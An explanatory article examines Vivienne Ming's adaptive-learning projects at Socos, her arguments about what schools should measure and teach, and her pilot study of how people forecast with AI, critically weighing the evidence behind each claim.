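# Vivienne Ming on AI in education and adaptive learning

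## What did Vivienne Ming build at Socos to model how students develop?

Vivienne Ming is an American theoretical neuroscientist and entrepreneur who works on artificial intelligence, learning and human development. She earned a degree in cognitive neuroscience at the University of California, San Diego, in 2000 and a doctorate in psychology at Carnegie Mellon University in 2006, then held a joint postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. She was chief scientist at Gild, which made recruiting software, and co-founded Socos, which began as an education company and later became a think tank that advises on AI, neuroscience and education reform. Wiley published her book *Robot-Proof* in March 2026.

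Ming's early work in education was in adaptive learning, in which software estimates what a learner knows or needs and uses that estimate to choose the next task or feedback. Researchers call the software's running estimate the student model. It can cover knowledge (such as how to add fractions), a skill, or a trait such as persistence. In a common design, an expert breaks the subject into concepts and labels every exercise with the concepts it requires. The software then raises or lowers its estimate for each concept as the student gets exercises right or wrong.

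At Socos, Ming tried to build such estimates with less of that scaffolding. One project, with the researcher Norma Ming, used what students wrote in online class discussions to predict their final grades. The other, Muse, was a service that asked parents questions about a child and sent them short activities to do together. An adaptive system has to predict how a learner will do, choose an activity based on that prediction, and leave the learner better off than they would otherwise have been. Good evidence that a system predicts well is only weak evidence that it chooses well or helps, and the two Socos projects reached very different stages of this process.

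### Predicting grades from class discussions

Norma and Vivienne Ming presented the grade research twice in 2012. *20. UMAP Workshops 2012*, a page in the dblp bibliography, lists their paper "Predicting student outcomes from unstructured data" at a Montreal workshop on personalised learning in July. In December they spoke at a workshop of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Cognitive Systems blog's *NIPS 2012 Workshop on Personalizing education with machine learning* (2012) describes the talk. The Mings wanted assessment to run continuously in the background, using writing that students already produce for their teachers instead of an extra test. They also had a practical reason to avoid the expert's list of concepts, because in many subjects nobody knows the conceptual structure well enough to write it down in the detail a conventional student model needs.

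Their data came from biology and economics courses that lasted five or six weeks. Students had to answer at least two discussion questions online each week. This requirement matters because a voluntary forum would have produced plenty of text from the keenest students but very little from those a teacher might worry about.

To turn the posts into numbers, the Mings used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. The method needs no labels. It groups "mirror" with "reflect" because the two words often appear in the same posts. In *Analyzing Online Learning Discourse using Probabilistic Topic Models*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues applied a topic model to 149 posts by a class of 22 fourth-graders who had spent three months studying light. They removed grammatical words such as articles and prepositions,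 which left a vocabulary of 749 words. One of the ten resulting topics had "sun", "earth", "moon" and "eclipse" among its top words, and another had "mirror", "shine", "reflect" and "bounce". The researchers read the word lists and the posts to name the topics, such as "Eclipses and seasons", and found a few hard to name.

The mixture of topics is useful because a simpler technique would assign each post to a single topic, and a student who connects two ideas in one post would get credit for only one of them. *A Review of the Trends and Challenges in Adopting Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes a comparison on student comments in which a topic model could identify several topics in one comment, while a clustering method assigned each comment just one.

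In the basic model, the probability of meeting a given word in a given post is

P(word | post) = sum over topics of P(word | topic) × P(topic | post)

Suppose a biology post is 70 per cent about cell chemistry and 30 per cent about ecology. If "enzyme" makes up 0.02 of the words in the chemistry topic and 0.001 of those in the ecology topic, the probability that a given word in the post is "enzyme" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143, or about one word in seventy.

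In practice the software has only the words and must infer both sets of numbers on the right-hand side. It starts with a guess and uses it to calculate how likely each word in each post is to have come from each topic. Under the guess above, an "enzyme" in this post came from the chemistry topic with probability 0.014 / 0.0143, or about 98 per cent. The software then uses these probabilities to recompute each post's topic shares and each topic's word frequencies, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

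The student model is a short list showing each topic's share of a student's writing. An ordinary statistical method is used to find which topic mixtures go with which grades among students whose grades are known. The same relationship is then used to predict other students' grades, and the predictions are compared with the grades they received.

*Visualizing and Assessing Knowledge from Unstructured Student Writing*, the journal version of the work by Ming and Ming, covers an introductory undergraduate biology course and a graduate economics course. The Mings tried two topic models. Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA), the model in the formula above, has no hierarchy of topics, and the researcher fixes their number in advance. Hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA) arranges topics in a tree. Words used throughout the course gather near the root, more specialised vocabulary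 gathers on the branches, and each post draws its words from one path between the root and a tip. The data help determine the number of branches. Both models predicted final grades significantly better than chance, and hLDA did better than pLSA.

hLDA's advantage over pLSA doesn't quite establish that knowledge in these courses is tree-shaped, because the models differ in more than hierarchy. pLSA fits the topic shares of every post freely, so the number of quantities it has to estimate grows with the number of posts, and it easily overfits to accidents of wording. hLDA puts a prior on its estimates, which pulls them towards plausible values and matters most when texts are short, as forum posts are. The natural third model to test would be a flat one with a similar prior. If hLDA beat that one too, the improvement could be attributed to the hierarchy.

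The Cognitive Systems blog reports that extra weeks of data improved the predictions. This is expected because more writing gives a steadier estimate of each student's mixture and later posts cover material closer to the end of the course. But in a six-week course, a forecast made after week five is nearly useless to a teacher, because it leaves only a week to help, compared with a month after week two.

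Predictions that are "significantly better than chance" show that the link between writing and grades was not luck, but they can still be wrong for most students. In a course with 200 students and five equally common grades, blind guessing would get about 20 per cent right. A model that got 30 per cent right would do much better than luck could plausibly explain, yet it would still give 140 students the wrong grade. A more demanding test would compare the topic model with simple predictors that a teacher already has, such as the number of words a student posts or the marks from the first assignment.

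The Mings called their talk "Inferring Conceptual Knowledge From Unstructured Student Writing", but topic models of this type ignore word order. They treat "Plants take in carbon dioxide and release oxygen" and the same sentence with the two gases swapped as identical, so a student's topic shares can reflect the right vocabulary even when the idea is wrong. Wrong ideas often have their own vocabulary, though. Sun and colleagues cite work by Bruce Sherin, who used related methods on interviews with students to separate misconceptions from scientific explanations and got results close to those of human coders. In the study by Sun's team, two people rated how relevant thirty posts were to five of the topics. The software's assignments agreed well with the ratings (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the two people agreed with each other even better. This supports the claim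 that topic models can identify what a post is about. It is harder to determine whether the writer has understood the topic, and a correlation with grades is only indirect evidence, since grades also reward diligence, fluent prose and, in some courses, the posts themselves.

Topic shares also depend on circumstance. In the fourth-grade class, a topic about snow and white light dominated the first week because snow had fallen and the children wanted to know why it was white. In a course with set discussion questions, much of what students write each week follows the question, so the informative part is how students differ when they answer the same one.

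The Mings meant the method to help teachers as well as to forecast. They projected the posts onto a two-dimensional map and coloured each point by when in the course the student wrote it, or by the student's final grade, so that teachers could relate patterns in the topic model to things they recognised. This seems a sensible use for an imperfect estimate, because a lecturer who sees a group of students drifting away from the rest of the discussion can read their posts and judge what is happening.

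The method does not include any decision about what to teach. The programme of the December workshop, NIPS's *Personalizing Education With Machine Learning* (2012), lists the Mings' talk under "Latent state inference", which means estimating something hidden, such as understanding, from something visible, such as writing. Talks on choosing the next teaching step were in a separate session called "Policy optimization". In that session, Min Chi presented a physics tutor that could either tell the student each step of a problem or ask the student to produce it. The software tracked the student's performance and the difficulty of the concept, counted learning gains as its reward, and used past data to work out which action worked best in which situation. Without a set of actions and a measured reward, a student model can describe a learner but gives no basis for recommending anything.

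### Muse

Ming saw prediction as insufficient, and called it a "cursed crystal ball" in an NPR story about Muse carried by WGLT (2016). She argued that telling parents their daughter will win a Nobel Prize makes the prize less likely, and that telling them their son may drop out in ninth grade may push him towards dropping out. She wanted instead to use AI to "optimize life outcomes" through small interventions that start at birth.

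Muse, an app for parents, was Ming's attempt at Socos to model how students develop. Every day it sent parents one yes-or-no question, designed either to collect information relevant to their child's prospects or to make them reflect. One of the information-gathering questions was whether a mother was the first in her family to go to college. Muse also suggested activities, which Quartz's *Muse, an AI-powered parenting bot, wants to help parents help their children succeed* (March 2018) describes as tailored to the individual child and aimed at 50 skills, including working memory, problem-solving and metacognition (noticing and steering one's own thinking). Children did not use the app themselves; parents read the suggestions and carried them out.

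Muse kept the idea of a student model but changed nearly everything around it. The grade studies used several weeks of writing from each student and an outcome known at the end of term, whereas Muse had one bit of information a day, supplied by a parent, and outcomes that were decades away. WGBH's copy of the NPR story, *Apps that aim to give parents superpowers* (2016), also mentions patterns in data that indicate "higher-order factors, like growth mindset", the belief that ability can grow with effort. The Mings had checked their topic models against course grades, but a measure of mindset and a forecast of adult life would each need a separate check.

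Ming nonetheless claimed in 2016 that Socos's service, Muse, would predict children's life outcomes. Vauhini Vara's investigation for Wired that May, headlined "We Will Literally Predict Their Life Outcomes", compared the claim with the product. It found that the activities sent to parents were mostly random. The engine meant to personalise them did not exist yet, and neither did the analysis of children's artwork and speech that had been described as part of Muse. The survey of testers covered about forty people.

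Software that has to learn which activity suits which child must start by trying activities without knowing, so the random activities are less damning than they sound. Random assignment is the cleanest way to do this, because the children who get one activity then do not differ systematically from those who get another. But it works only if somebody measures the results on enough children. Forty testers spread over 50 skills is fewer than one family per skill, and finding out whether an activity that helps a shy four-year-old also helps a restless one would take even more families. Vara found a product at an early stage, but Ming had described it as if it were further along.

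If X is what Muse knows about a child and Y is a later outcome, such as finishing school, a prediction is the average Y among children with the same X. To choose an activity, the software needs, for each possible activity *a*, the average Y that would result if children with that X were given *a*. A good prediction may be no help in making that choice. Whether a mother was the first in her family to attend college may well help predict how her child does at school, but no bedtime activity can change that fact about her. Whether anyone in the house reads aloud may be a weak predictor but easy to change.

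The benefit of the whole service is the average outcome with Muse minus the average outcome the same families would have had without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one child. Ming's crystal-ball argument adds another difficulty, because a warning that leads to effective help turns out false. A service that both forecasts and intervenes therefore cannot be judged by how many of its forecasts come true. Evaluating it requires a comparison group of similar families who do not get the intervention.

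Benjamin York and Susanna Loeb at Stanford had shown that this was feasible with a much simpler tool. *One Step at a Time* (2014) describes their controlled trial of a programme that texted parents of preschoolers in San Francisco small, easy activities to prepare their children for reading. Parents who received the messages did more of these activities at home, and their children gained in some areas of early literacy. The programme did not model the individual child or make forecasts about adulthood. The trial measured something that could change within a school year, and its control group allows the gain to be credited to the messages. The result lends some support to Muse's premise that brief prompts to parents can affect children, but it doesn't show whether tailoring the prompts with AI adds anything. Socos could have tested that by sending tailored activities to half of Muse's families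 and random ones, which it already had, to the rest.

No such trial of Muse is known. Socos documented only that it could predict grades in courses a few weeks long. It had a design for choosing activities but, as of May 2016, no working engine, and changing children's lives was an aspiration. Muse outlasted the Wired investigation. Nearly two years later, Quartz was still describing its tailored activities and reported that its goal was not to turn out small, data-optimised geniuses. Ming told the site, "My purpose is building better human beings."

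## What does Ming think schools should measure and teach?

Ming's idea of a better human being came partly from her work in hiring. On a podcast by Oxford's Saïd Business School (2018), she recalled building software to estimate what students knew and then, as chief scientist at Gild, finding that technical competence, though necessary, did little to distinguish great programmers from good ones. This led her to reconsider what education is for. Her answer was "happy, healthy, impactful lives", with grades, university places and good jobs mattering only as steps towards them.

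### The craftsman and the tools

Ming sets out her complaint about schools in UC San Diego Today's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof*, and her case about automation in *Becoming Robot-Proof*, an extract from her book. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Schools mostly teach and grade well-posed problems, where people already understand the question and know a way to the answer.
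2. AI now answers such problems better, faster and more cheaply than people do.
3. No routine skill is safe from automation in the long run, so schools cannot solve the problem by guessing which skills will last.
4. Schools should therefore develop the abilities that let people learn whatever they turn out to need, and give them practice on ill-posed problems, which lack an understood question, a known method or both.

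A teacher could make the same topic into a well-posed or an ill-posed problem. A well-posed version might ask, "The canteen cooks 400 lunches a day and throws away 15 per cent of them. How many does it waste in a five-day week?" The answer is 300, which is easy to mark. An ill-posed version might ask, "Our canteen wastes too much food. What should we do?" Pupils have to decide whether waste means unsold meals or scraps on plates, find out whether children dislike the food or run out of time to eat it, decide what result would show that they were wrong, and then try something.

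Pupils still need percentages in the open version, because without them they can't tell whether the plan worked. Ming says schools should certainly teach skills like programming, factoring a polynomial and writing a grammatical sentence. She calls these the tools of a craftsman, and says "a craftsman without their tools is hobbled". She objects to schools that teach the tools but neglect the person who will use them.

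Ming's argument is weakest where it concludes that schools need a new curriculum because AI can supply answers for free. If AI can factor polynomials for free, nobody will pay a person to do it, but doing it may still be how a student comes to understand algebra. Ming's own comparison suggests this. On The Model Health Show's *How Artificial Intelligence is Making Humans Dumber*, she likened early chatbots to her doctoral students at Berkeley, who "know everything and they understand nothing", and said her job was to teach them what to do when knowledge runs out. Those students had already spent many years working through well-posed problems.

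Ming also says that AI can't go beyond what humanity already knows. A curriculum shouldn't depend on her being right about that. A chatbot can write a plan for the canteen in seconds, and it may be good. The better reason to give pupils the task is that somebody has to find out why children at this particular school leave their lunch and decide what the school should care about.

### What counts as meta-learning

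Ming's name for the abilities in the fourth step is meta-learning. She told The Model Health Show that what united the people who had them was that they had learned how to learn. Her lists vary from one interview to the next, but these qualities recur or stand out:

| Quality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | Reasoning and learning well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones |
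| Working memory and attention | Holding information in mind while using it, and staying focused |
| Literacy and numeracy | Reading, writing and handling numbers |
| Metacognition | Noticing and steering one's own thinking, for example by judging one's work or changing strategy |
| Mindset | Believing that ability can grow and that effort will pay off |
| Emotional regulation | Managing feelings well enough to keep going |
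| Resilience | Being likely to succeed after a failure |
| Creativity | Producing ideas that are both new and useful |
| Curiosity | Wanting to find things out |
| Intellectual humility | Hearing "you're wrong" with interest |
| Perspective-taking | Working out what other people think, including what they think about one's own thoughts |
| Communication and leadership | Getting ideas across and helping a group act on them |
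| Purpose | Believing in something larger than oneself and being willing to make sacrifices for it |

Schools already teach or measure much of this list. Literacy and numeracy are the core of primary education, and general cognitive ability correlates strongly with scores on tests such as the SAT, the American college admission exam. Ming sometimes overstates the contrast. In Deborah Kalb Books' *Q&A with Vivienne Ming* (2026), she said that IQ did not predict who worked best with AI in one of her experiments, but then named fluid intelligence, a large part of what IQ tests measure, as one of the strongest predictors.

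Ming advises parents and teachers to start early with rich conversation, reading and varied experiences, which support working memory and fluid intelligence. She thinks these help most up to an age of about five to eight, and that adults are mostly maintaining what they have. For older children, she told UC San Diego Today, teachers should reward questions as well as answers, and let pupils fail in ways that teach them something. A teacher running the canteen project might also have pupils write down the cook's objections to their plan, to practise seeing it from someone else's perspective. According to NDTV's summary of an article Ming wrote for CNBC, she also recommends open-ended problems and surroundings that make chance discoveries more likely.

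Ming's most distinctive suggestion is the failure diary, which Kawasaki (2026), in *What Makes Humans Remarkable in the Age of AI with Vivienne Ming*, calls a "failure resume". The child records a mistake and later adds what came of it. For example, a child might write about the embarrassment of admitting confusion in class, then add a week later that the teacher's explanation made the next topic easy. Without the second entry, the child would remember only the embarrassment. Ming cautions that an exercise in resilience teaches only failure if it is so hard that the child simply fails.

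Early reading has the firmest support of these suggestions, thanks to the San Francisco trial of text messages to parents.

### Do grades and test scores predict anything?

Ming writes in *Becoming Robot-Proof* that knowledge and skills, along with the grades, test scores and degrees that certify them, "simply aren't predictive of employability and other life outcomes". This is a much stronger claim than saying they are incomplete. Her early grade studies had used final marks as their measure.

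Her main evidence is from Gild. The company rated software developers on their contributions to public and open-source projects and on their work history, according to the World Economic Forum's *How big data is changing recruitment forever* (2015). BigDATAwire (2013) describes an algorithm that searched the web for programming talent, and quotes Ming as saying the usual markers for hiring could be "profoundly wrong". She now says the data set covered 122 million working professionals. Gild's clients already knew about the graduates of elite universities and wanted equally good people without that pedigree.

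Ming's accounts of the results differ in strength. In 2018 she said that grades and test scores did not predict the highest-quality work, that a computer science degree from Stanford predicted it modestly, and that motivation predicted it far better. Thought Sparks' *Vivienne Ming on Building Robot-Proof Humans* reports that social intelligence predicted the quality of developers' code as strongly as it predicted the deals that salespeople closed. On The Model Health Show, Ming said an elite university added little "once I knew other things about you". With that qualification, a factor can add little and still predict success by itself. If good grades come from ability and persistence, for example, they will predict success well on their own but add little to a model that already includes measures of both.

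Gild's developers had also already become developers. Colleges and employers had filtered many of them, partly by grades and test scores, and filtering shrinks a correlation. Height matters enormously in basketball, for example, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it says much less about who plays best. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population, and *u* is the spread of scores among those who got through the filter divided by the spread among everyone, the correlation among those who got through is about

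r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 when a filter halves the spread. A data set of 122 million people doesn't correct this, because the people whom the filter removed are still missing. Code quality is also a narrow outcome from which to draw conclusions about people's lives.

Research that follows applicants and students gives a different picture. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) linked admissions records from several highly selective American colleges to test scores and income tax records. It found SAT and ACT scores "highly predictive of post-college success", even after adjusting for how much the college itself improved its students' prospects. According to a summary of the study by Opportunity Insights (2023), applicants with high academic ratings were 3.6 percentage points more likely than other applicants to reach the top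 1 per cent of earners, against an average of 11.4 per cent, and 7.3 points more likely to work at a prestigious firm, against an average of 22.4 per cent. Both differences are about a third of the average. Most of the highly rated applicants still did not reach the top 1 per cent, which leaves much for other qualities to explain.

On degrees, the same study found that attending one of these colleges instead of an average flagship public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent by half and almost tripled the chance of a job at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was much smaller. Ming's "positive but modest" describes that average effect fairly but understates the effect on access to elite jobs.

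The best academic predictor depends on who is in the sample. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) found that, among students of similar race, gender and social background, test scores predicted first-year marks four times better than school grades did. Nearly everyone admitted to these colleges had excellent school grades, so grades do little to distinguish between them. Grades predict well in broader samples. Quartz's *To predict a student's future success, look at their grades* describes an analysis of four data sets from Europe and the United States, in which grades and personality correlated more strongly than IQ with later outcomes such as wages and arrests. In one data set, which followed 2,298 Americans for ten years, a personality test was twice as predictive of wages as IQ and four times as predictive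 of health. These results support Ming on the importance of personal qualities but contradict her on grades, which probably predict later outcomes because steady work and self-control help students earn them.

Ming has relied on test scores herself. In the Saïd Business School interview she cited Raj Chetty's research on "lost Einsteins", which she said found that poor children with the best maths results were no more likely to get a patent than rich children with the worst. She was right to call this a tragedy, but it is one only if the maths results identified real talent.

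### Can schools teach these qualities?

Ming says that qualities such as purpose and resilience predict life outcomes, "probably causally", and that people can change them. If adults with a strong sense of purpose earn more and live longer, purpose predicts success but may not cause it, since a rewarding job and good health can also give people a sense of purpose. Even if purpose does cause success, schools may have no lesson that produces it. Asked how anyone could know what children will need in twenty years, Ming replied that resilience predicts good lives so widely today that she cannot imagine a world where it doesn't help. That is a reasonable argument that resilience will stay useful, but it doesn't show that teaching can increase it.

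Growth mindset is the quality on her list that researchers have tested most thoroughly in schools. Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Cultivating lifelong learners* describes randomised trials that Eric Bettinger and colleagues ran in Norway. One group of students followed a growth-mindset curriculum, while the other learned about the brain without the growth-mindset message.

The largest American trial of this kind found a small benefit. In *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, Yeager and colleagues (2019) tested an online lesson of less than an hour with more than 12,000 ninth-graders in 65 public schools. The lesson raised lower-achieving students' average grades by 0.10 of a grade point, or about 0.11 standard deviations, which is equivalent to two in five of them moving up one letter grade in one of their four core subjects. This is a worthwhile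 gain for such a short lesson, though not a life-changing one.

Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) were more sceptical in *Do growth mindset interventions impact students' academic achievement?*, which pooled 63 studies and more than 97,000 students. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, enough to put a typical student in the mindset group ahead of 52 per cent of the comparison group instead of 50. It was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and in the six best-designed studies it was 0.02. Struggling students can still benefit modestly when the average effect for everyone is near zero. But the trials don't support Ming's 2018 claim that growth-mindset programmes were among the interventions that could be "phenomenally reliable" when properly applied.

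She has a partial reply. *Becoming Robot-Proof* says that no online course or six-week programme can produce meta-learning, which takes years to develop. She also thinks a belief in effort lasts only if it is true. In Dialogue Review's *Dr Vivienne Ming, Hardwired for humanity*, she describes research in which students were filmed solving maths problems. Most students who frowned at a wrong answer tended to give up, but MIT students who frowned tried harder, which she attributes to a lifetime of seeing effort rewarded. If she is right, a child whose effort has rarely been rewarded needs a better chance of success as well as a better attitude. Yeager and colleagues' results fit this view, since the lesson raised grades more in schools where other students approved of taking on challenges. The longer, broader programme Ming has in mind still needs its own trial.

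Ming doesn't want schools or parents to rank children by these qualities. She said that for Muse, Socos looked for the qualities that were changing fastest in each child and chose activities to match, though she admitted that nobody really knew whether this worked better than building on strengths or repairing weaknesses. A child's rate of change is harder to measure than their current level, because the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If each score has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of the variation between children is real, and the two scores correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33, so about two-thirds of the apparent variation in how fast children are changing would be noise.

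High stakes would make matters worse, because pupils would know which answers to give on a resilience questionnaire that helped decide college places. Selective American colleges already try to judge such qualities by rating leadership and activities outside class. Chetty and colleagues found that the weight placed on non-academic credentials was one of three factors that favour applicants from rich families, and that none of the three was associated with greater success after college. Test scores did better, in that Friedman and colleagues found they did not underpredict how well less advantaged students would do at college.

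## How does Ming think students should and should not use AI?

Ming wants students to use AI, as long as it extends their thinking rather than replacing it. In *What We're Getting Wrong About AI and Productivity*, an episode of the podcast People Managing People, she gave a way to tell the difference: after turning the tool off, people should be better than they were before they used it. She rejects the comparison between AI and calculators. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to do with it, whereas AI can do the whole assignment.

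Her everyday example is satellite navigation. She turns on the directions, then tries to beat the suggested route using what she knows about the town, such as that a football game will block a left turn. She has asked her Berkeley class to redesign a navigation app so that people are better off when they arrive than when they set out.

Ming's "golden rule" for AI tutors is that they should never give students the answer. If they do, she says, students "never learn anything", though on the podcast she limited this claim to most students. The tutor should instead ask questions that help students work out the answer themselves. For example, if a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, the tutor might ask whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. The student can then see that the total is smaller than one of the numbers added, and look for the mistake.

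Ming calls this kind of deliberate difficulty "productive friction." It has to make the student do the thinking that the task is meant to teach, so the difficulty of using a slow website, for example, doesn't count.

### The Nemesis prompt

Students can add friction to an ordinary chatbot by changing what they ask for. While writing *Robot-Proof*, Ming drafted each chapter herself, then told the AI that it was her nemesis, a lifelong enemy who had found every mistake she had ever made. She asked it to explain in detail what was wrong with the draft and how to improve it. She told UC San Diego Today that she would then have the AI act as a bored reader and ask why the chapter didn't matter to them. In her Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, she suggests a smaller version, which is to ask an AI for the strongest argument against its answer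 before accepting it.

Suppose a history class has to write an essay on whether the printing press caused the Reformation. One student pastes the question into a chatbot, gets a competent essay about Luther's pamphlets and hands it in. Ming calls this student an automator. If the teacher asks him the next day why an earlier reform movement flourished without printing, he can't answer.

A second student starts by writing a page of his own. He argues that the press was decisive because Jan Hus, a reformer without one, was burned in 1415, while Luther survived. He then asks the AI to attack the page:

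1. The AI objects that Hus's followers controlled much of Bohemia in the 1420s, before Gutenberg had printed anything. The student looks this up, finds that it is true, and narrows his claim. The press did not make reform possible, but it helped reform spread across Europe.
2. The AI objects that most Germans could not read. The student rejects this, because his textbook describes people reading pamphlets aloud to others, and he adds that point to the essay.
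3. The student asks what evidence would show that he is wrong. The AI suggests comparing towns that had a press with similar towns that did not. He can't do that by Friday, but he now knows what his argument predicts and puts it in his conclusion.

Ming calls this student a cyborg, someone who argues with an AI and revises their thinking as a result. She describes a third type, the validator, who would write the same first page and ask the AI for evidence to support it. That student would probably repeat the original mistake in more fluent prose.

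The second step shows that the Nemesis prompt requires a student to know enough to reject bad objections. A chatbot told to find faults will find some in any draft, even a good one. A student who knows too little may simply accept the AI's criticism, which is another way of letting it do the thinking. The prompt therefore makes the knowledge that schools teach more useful, and it probably suits a sixth-former better than a nine-year-old.

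Ming advises parents of younger children to set an example. She told Worth that they should use AI aloud with their children, argue with it, and struggle to explain why it is wrong when they catch a mistake.

### The Berkeley forecasting experiment

Ming's three types come from a forecasting experiment. She says in interviews that small groups of Berkeley students had an hour to make ten predictions, such as the price of oil in six months. Forecasting is useful as a test because an AI cannot have memorised the answers and polished writing does not improve the score.

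Ming published the results in July 2026 as a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. The main study had 78 participants, 42 Berkeley students and 36 other local adults. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and fourteen had one of four language models. Each team drew ten questions from a pool of thirty taken from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events.

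Ming scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is

100 × the average of (p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 4 if it happens and 64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Saying 50 per cent every time earns 25. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that a steady forecaster would have to give the correct outcome every time to earn it.

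| Group | People | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 62% |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 | 77% |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 68% |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 44% |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Polymarket | – | 3.5 | 81% |

The cyborgs did better than the best single models, which scored 4.6, and nearly matched the market. Their lead over the average of the four models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The validators did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent to every question.

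Across all three types, people with AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than the 14.7 of people without it. This average matters for schools because a school that gives its students chatbots will have all three types of users.

Cyborgs made up 21 per cent of the people who had AI. That is higher than the figures Ming gave to UC San Diego Today (10 per cent of Berkeley students) and Deborah Kalb Books (5 to 10 per cent of teams).

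Ming has said in interviews that the automators submitted the AI's answer and did about as well as the AI. But they scored 10.4, worse than the 7.1 that even the weakest model scored by itself. Either they changed the answers for the worse, or they prompted the AI in a way that got worse answers than Ming got when she tested the models alone.

She has also said that it barely mattered which model people used. Working alone, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were well ahead of the small open model Llama 3.1. But Ming doesn't report how accurate people were with each model, and nine cyborgs spread over four models would be about two per model. Her evidence is about people's traits. Among those with AI, general cognitive ability hardly predicted accuracy, while perspective-taking predicted it modestly (a correlation of 0.32 with lower error). In a podcast transcript on Castmagic, she says that as AIs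 get smarter, "so does the hybrid intelligence", which implies that the choice of model should matter.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Ming presents the study as a pilot and acknowledges several weaknesses. The most important is that she sorted people into types afterwards, based on how they had worked, instead of assigning them a style beforehand. The cyborgs were more curious, more humble and better at perspective-taking than the rest. Among people who worked without AI, those with more of these traits also made better forecasts. The cyborgs may therefore have done well because they argued with the AI, or because they would have forecast well anyway. Ming plans a larger study that will assign people to a style where possible, which is the right way to test these explanations.

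There may also have been fewer independent cases than the table lists, because the nine cyborgs may have come from just three teams. The three types had 24, 9 and 9 members, all multiples of three, and Ming mentions cyborg teams in interviews. People who discuss the same questions with the same AI will tend to make similar forecasts, so nine of them provide much less evidence than nine people working separately.

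The data need checking as well. Ming excluded one participant whose score was slightly below zero. An average of squares can't be negative, so the score must have been recorded or calculated incorrectly, and there could be other errors. The remaining people without AI had surprisingly similar scores. The published confidence interval implies that about two-thirds of them were within a point of their average, even though different teams answered different questions and some sets of questions were presumably harder.

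Ming does not report whether the teams could look up Polymarket's prices. This matters for the comparison with Polymarket because anyone who copied the prices would have matched the market without any insight. *The copier line*, an essay on forecasting benchmarks, describes an AI model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. One Slashdot reader also complained that people without AI had little chance if they could not research the questions.

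AI alone may now be harder to beat than it was in Ming's test. The same essay describes a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, pointing out that professionals still lead language models in quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus.

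Ming's most striking claim, which she made to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI's cyborg problem*, is that students' gamma activity, a pattern of fast brain waves, fell by roughly 40 per cent when they handed a question to the AI. She compared the drop to going from a hard maths problem to watching television. The recordings came from seven volunteers. She is much more cautious in her write-up than in her interviews, calling gamma a contested measure of engagement and saying she reports the result only to motivate further work. It would not be surprising if people thought less while copying an answer, but that would not show that the habit does lasting harm.

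For education, the largest gap is that the experiment measured people's accuracy only while they had the AI. Nobody was taught anything or tested afterwards without it, so a cyborg might have made an excellent forecast of the oil price in that hour without understanding oil any better.

### A model that would not give answers

Ming also tried to create cyborgs by changing the AI. She retrained the weakest of the open models to withhold answers and ask questions, and gave it to a separate group of thirty people in ten teams. She recalls students telling it to stop being Socrates and just give them the price of oil. They rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

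Ming told UC San Diego Today that twice as many students became cyborgs. If the starting share was the 10 per cent she gave in the same interview, about 80 per cent still did not. The published increase is smaller, from 21 per cent (nine of 42 people) to 30 per cent (nine of 30). If the two kinds of AI worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40 per cent of the time. If whole teams switched together, the comparison is between three of 14 teams and three of ten, which is even weaker evidence of a difference.

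The people who would have been automators scored 14.9 with this model, about the same as people with no AI, so they lost the tool's benefit to their forecasts. In a classroom that could be a good result, since a student who can't copy has to do the work. But they may also have ignored the questions and guessed, and accuracy scores can't show which happened.

### What a benchmark for tutors would have to measure

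Ming criticises AI companies for testing what their systems can do alone. She says her question-asking model "scores zero on every standard benchmark" because it never answers, so a company that optimises for those benchmarks has no reason to build it. This seems right, though the satisfaction ratings are probably a bigger obstacle, since few companies would launch a product that its users rated 1 out of 10.

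A model's ability to solve problems alone also matters for tutoring. A tutor that can't solve an equation can't identify which line of a student's working is wrong, and its questions may mislead the student further. So a tutoring benchmark should supplement the existing tests rather than replace them.

At her nonprofit, The Human Trust, Ming is beginning to develop a Hybrid Intelligence Index, which would score a person and an AI together. It would also measure how AI affects people over time, including their creativity and risk of dying. A joint score makes sense for a workplace that only needs good forecasts, but it could be badly misleading for homework, because a student who let a strong model do the work would score well even without learning anything.

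Ming's own test, whether people are better once the tool is off, is closer to what schools need, but it is too easy to pass because most students improve with a month's practice of any kind. Suppose a class scores 50 on an algebra test, spends a month with an AI tutor, and then scores 60 without it. The tutor passes Ming's test, but if similar students reached 65 with a textbook in the same time, the class would have done five points better with the textbook. Evaluating a tutor therefore requires a comparison group, just as evaluating Muse did.

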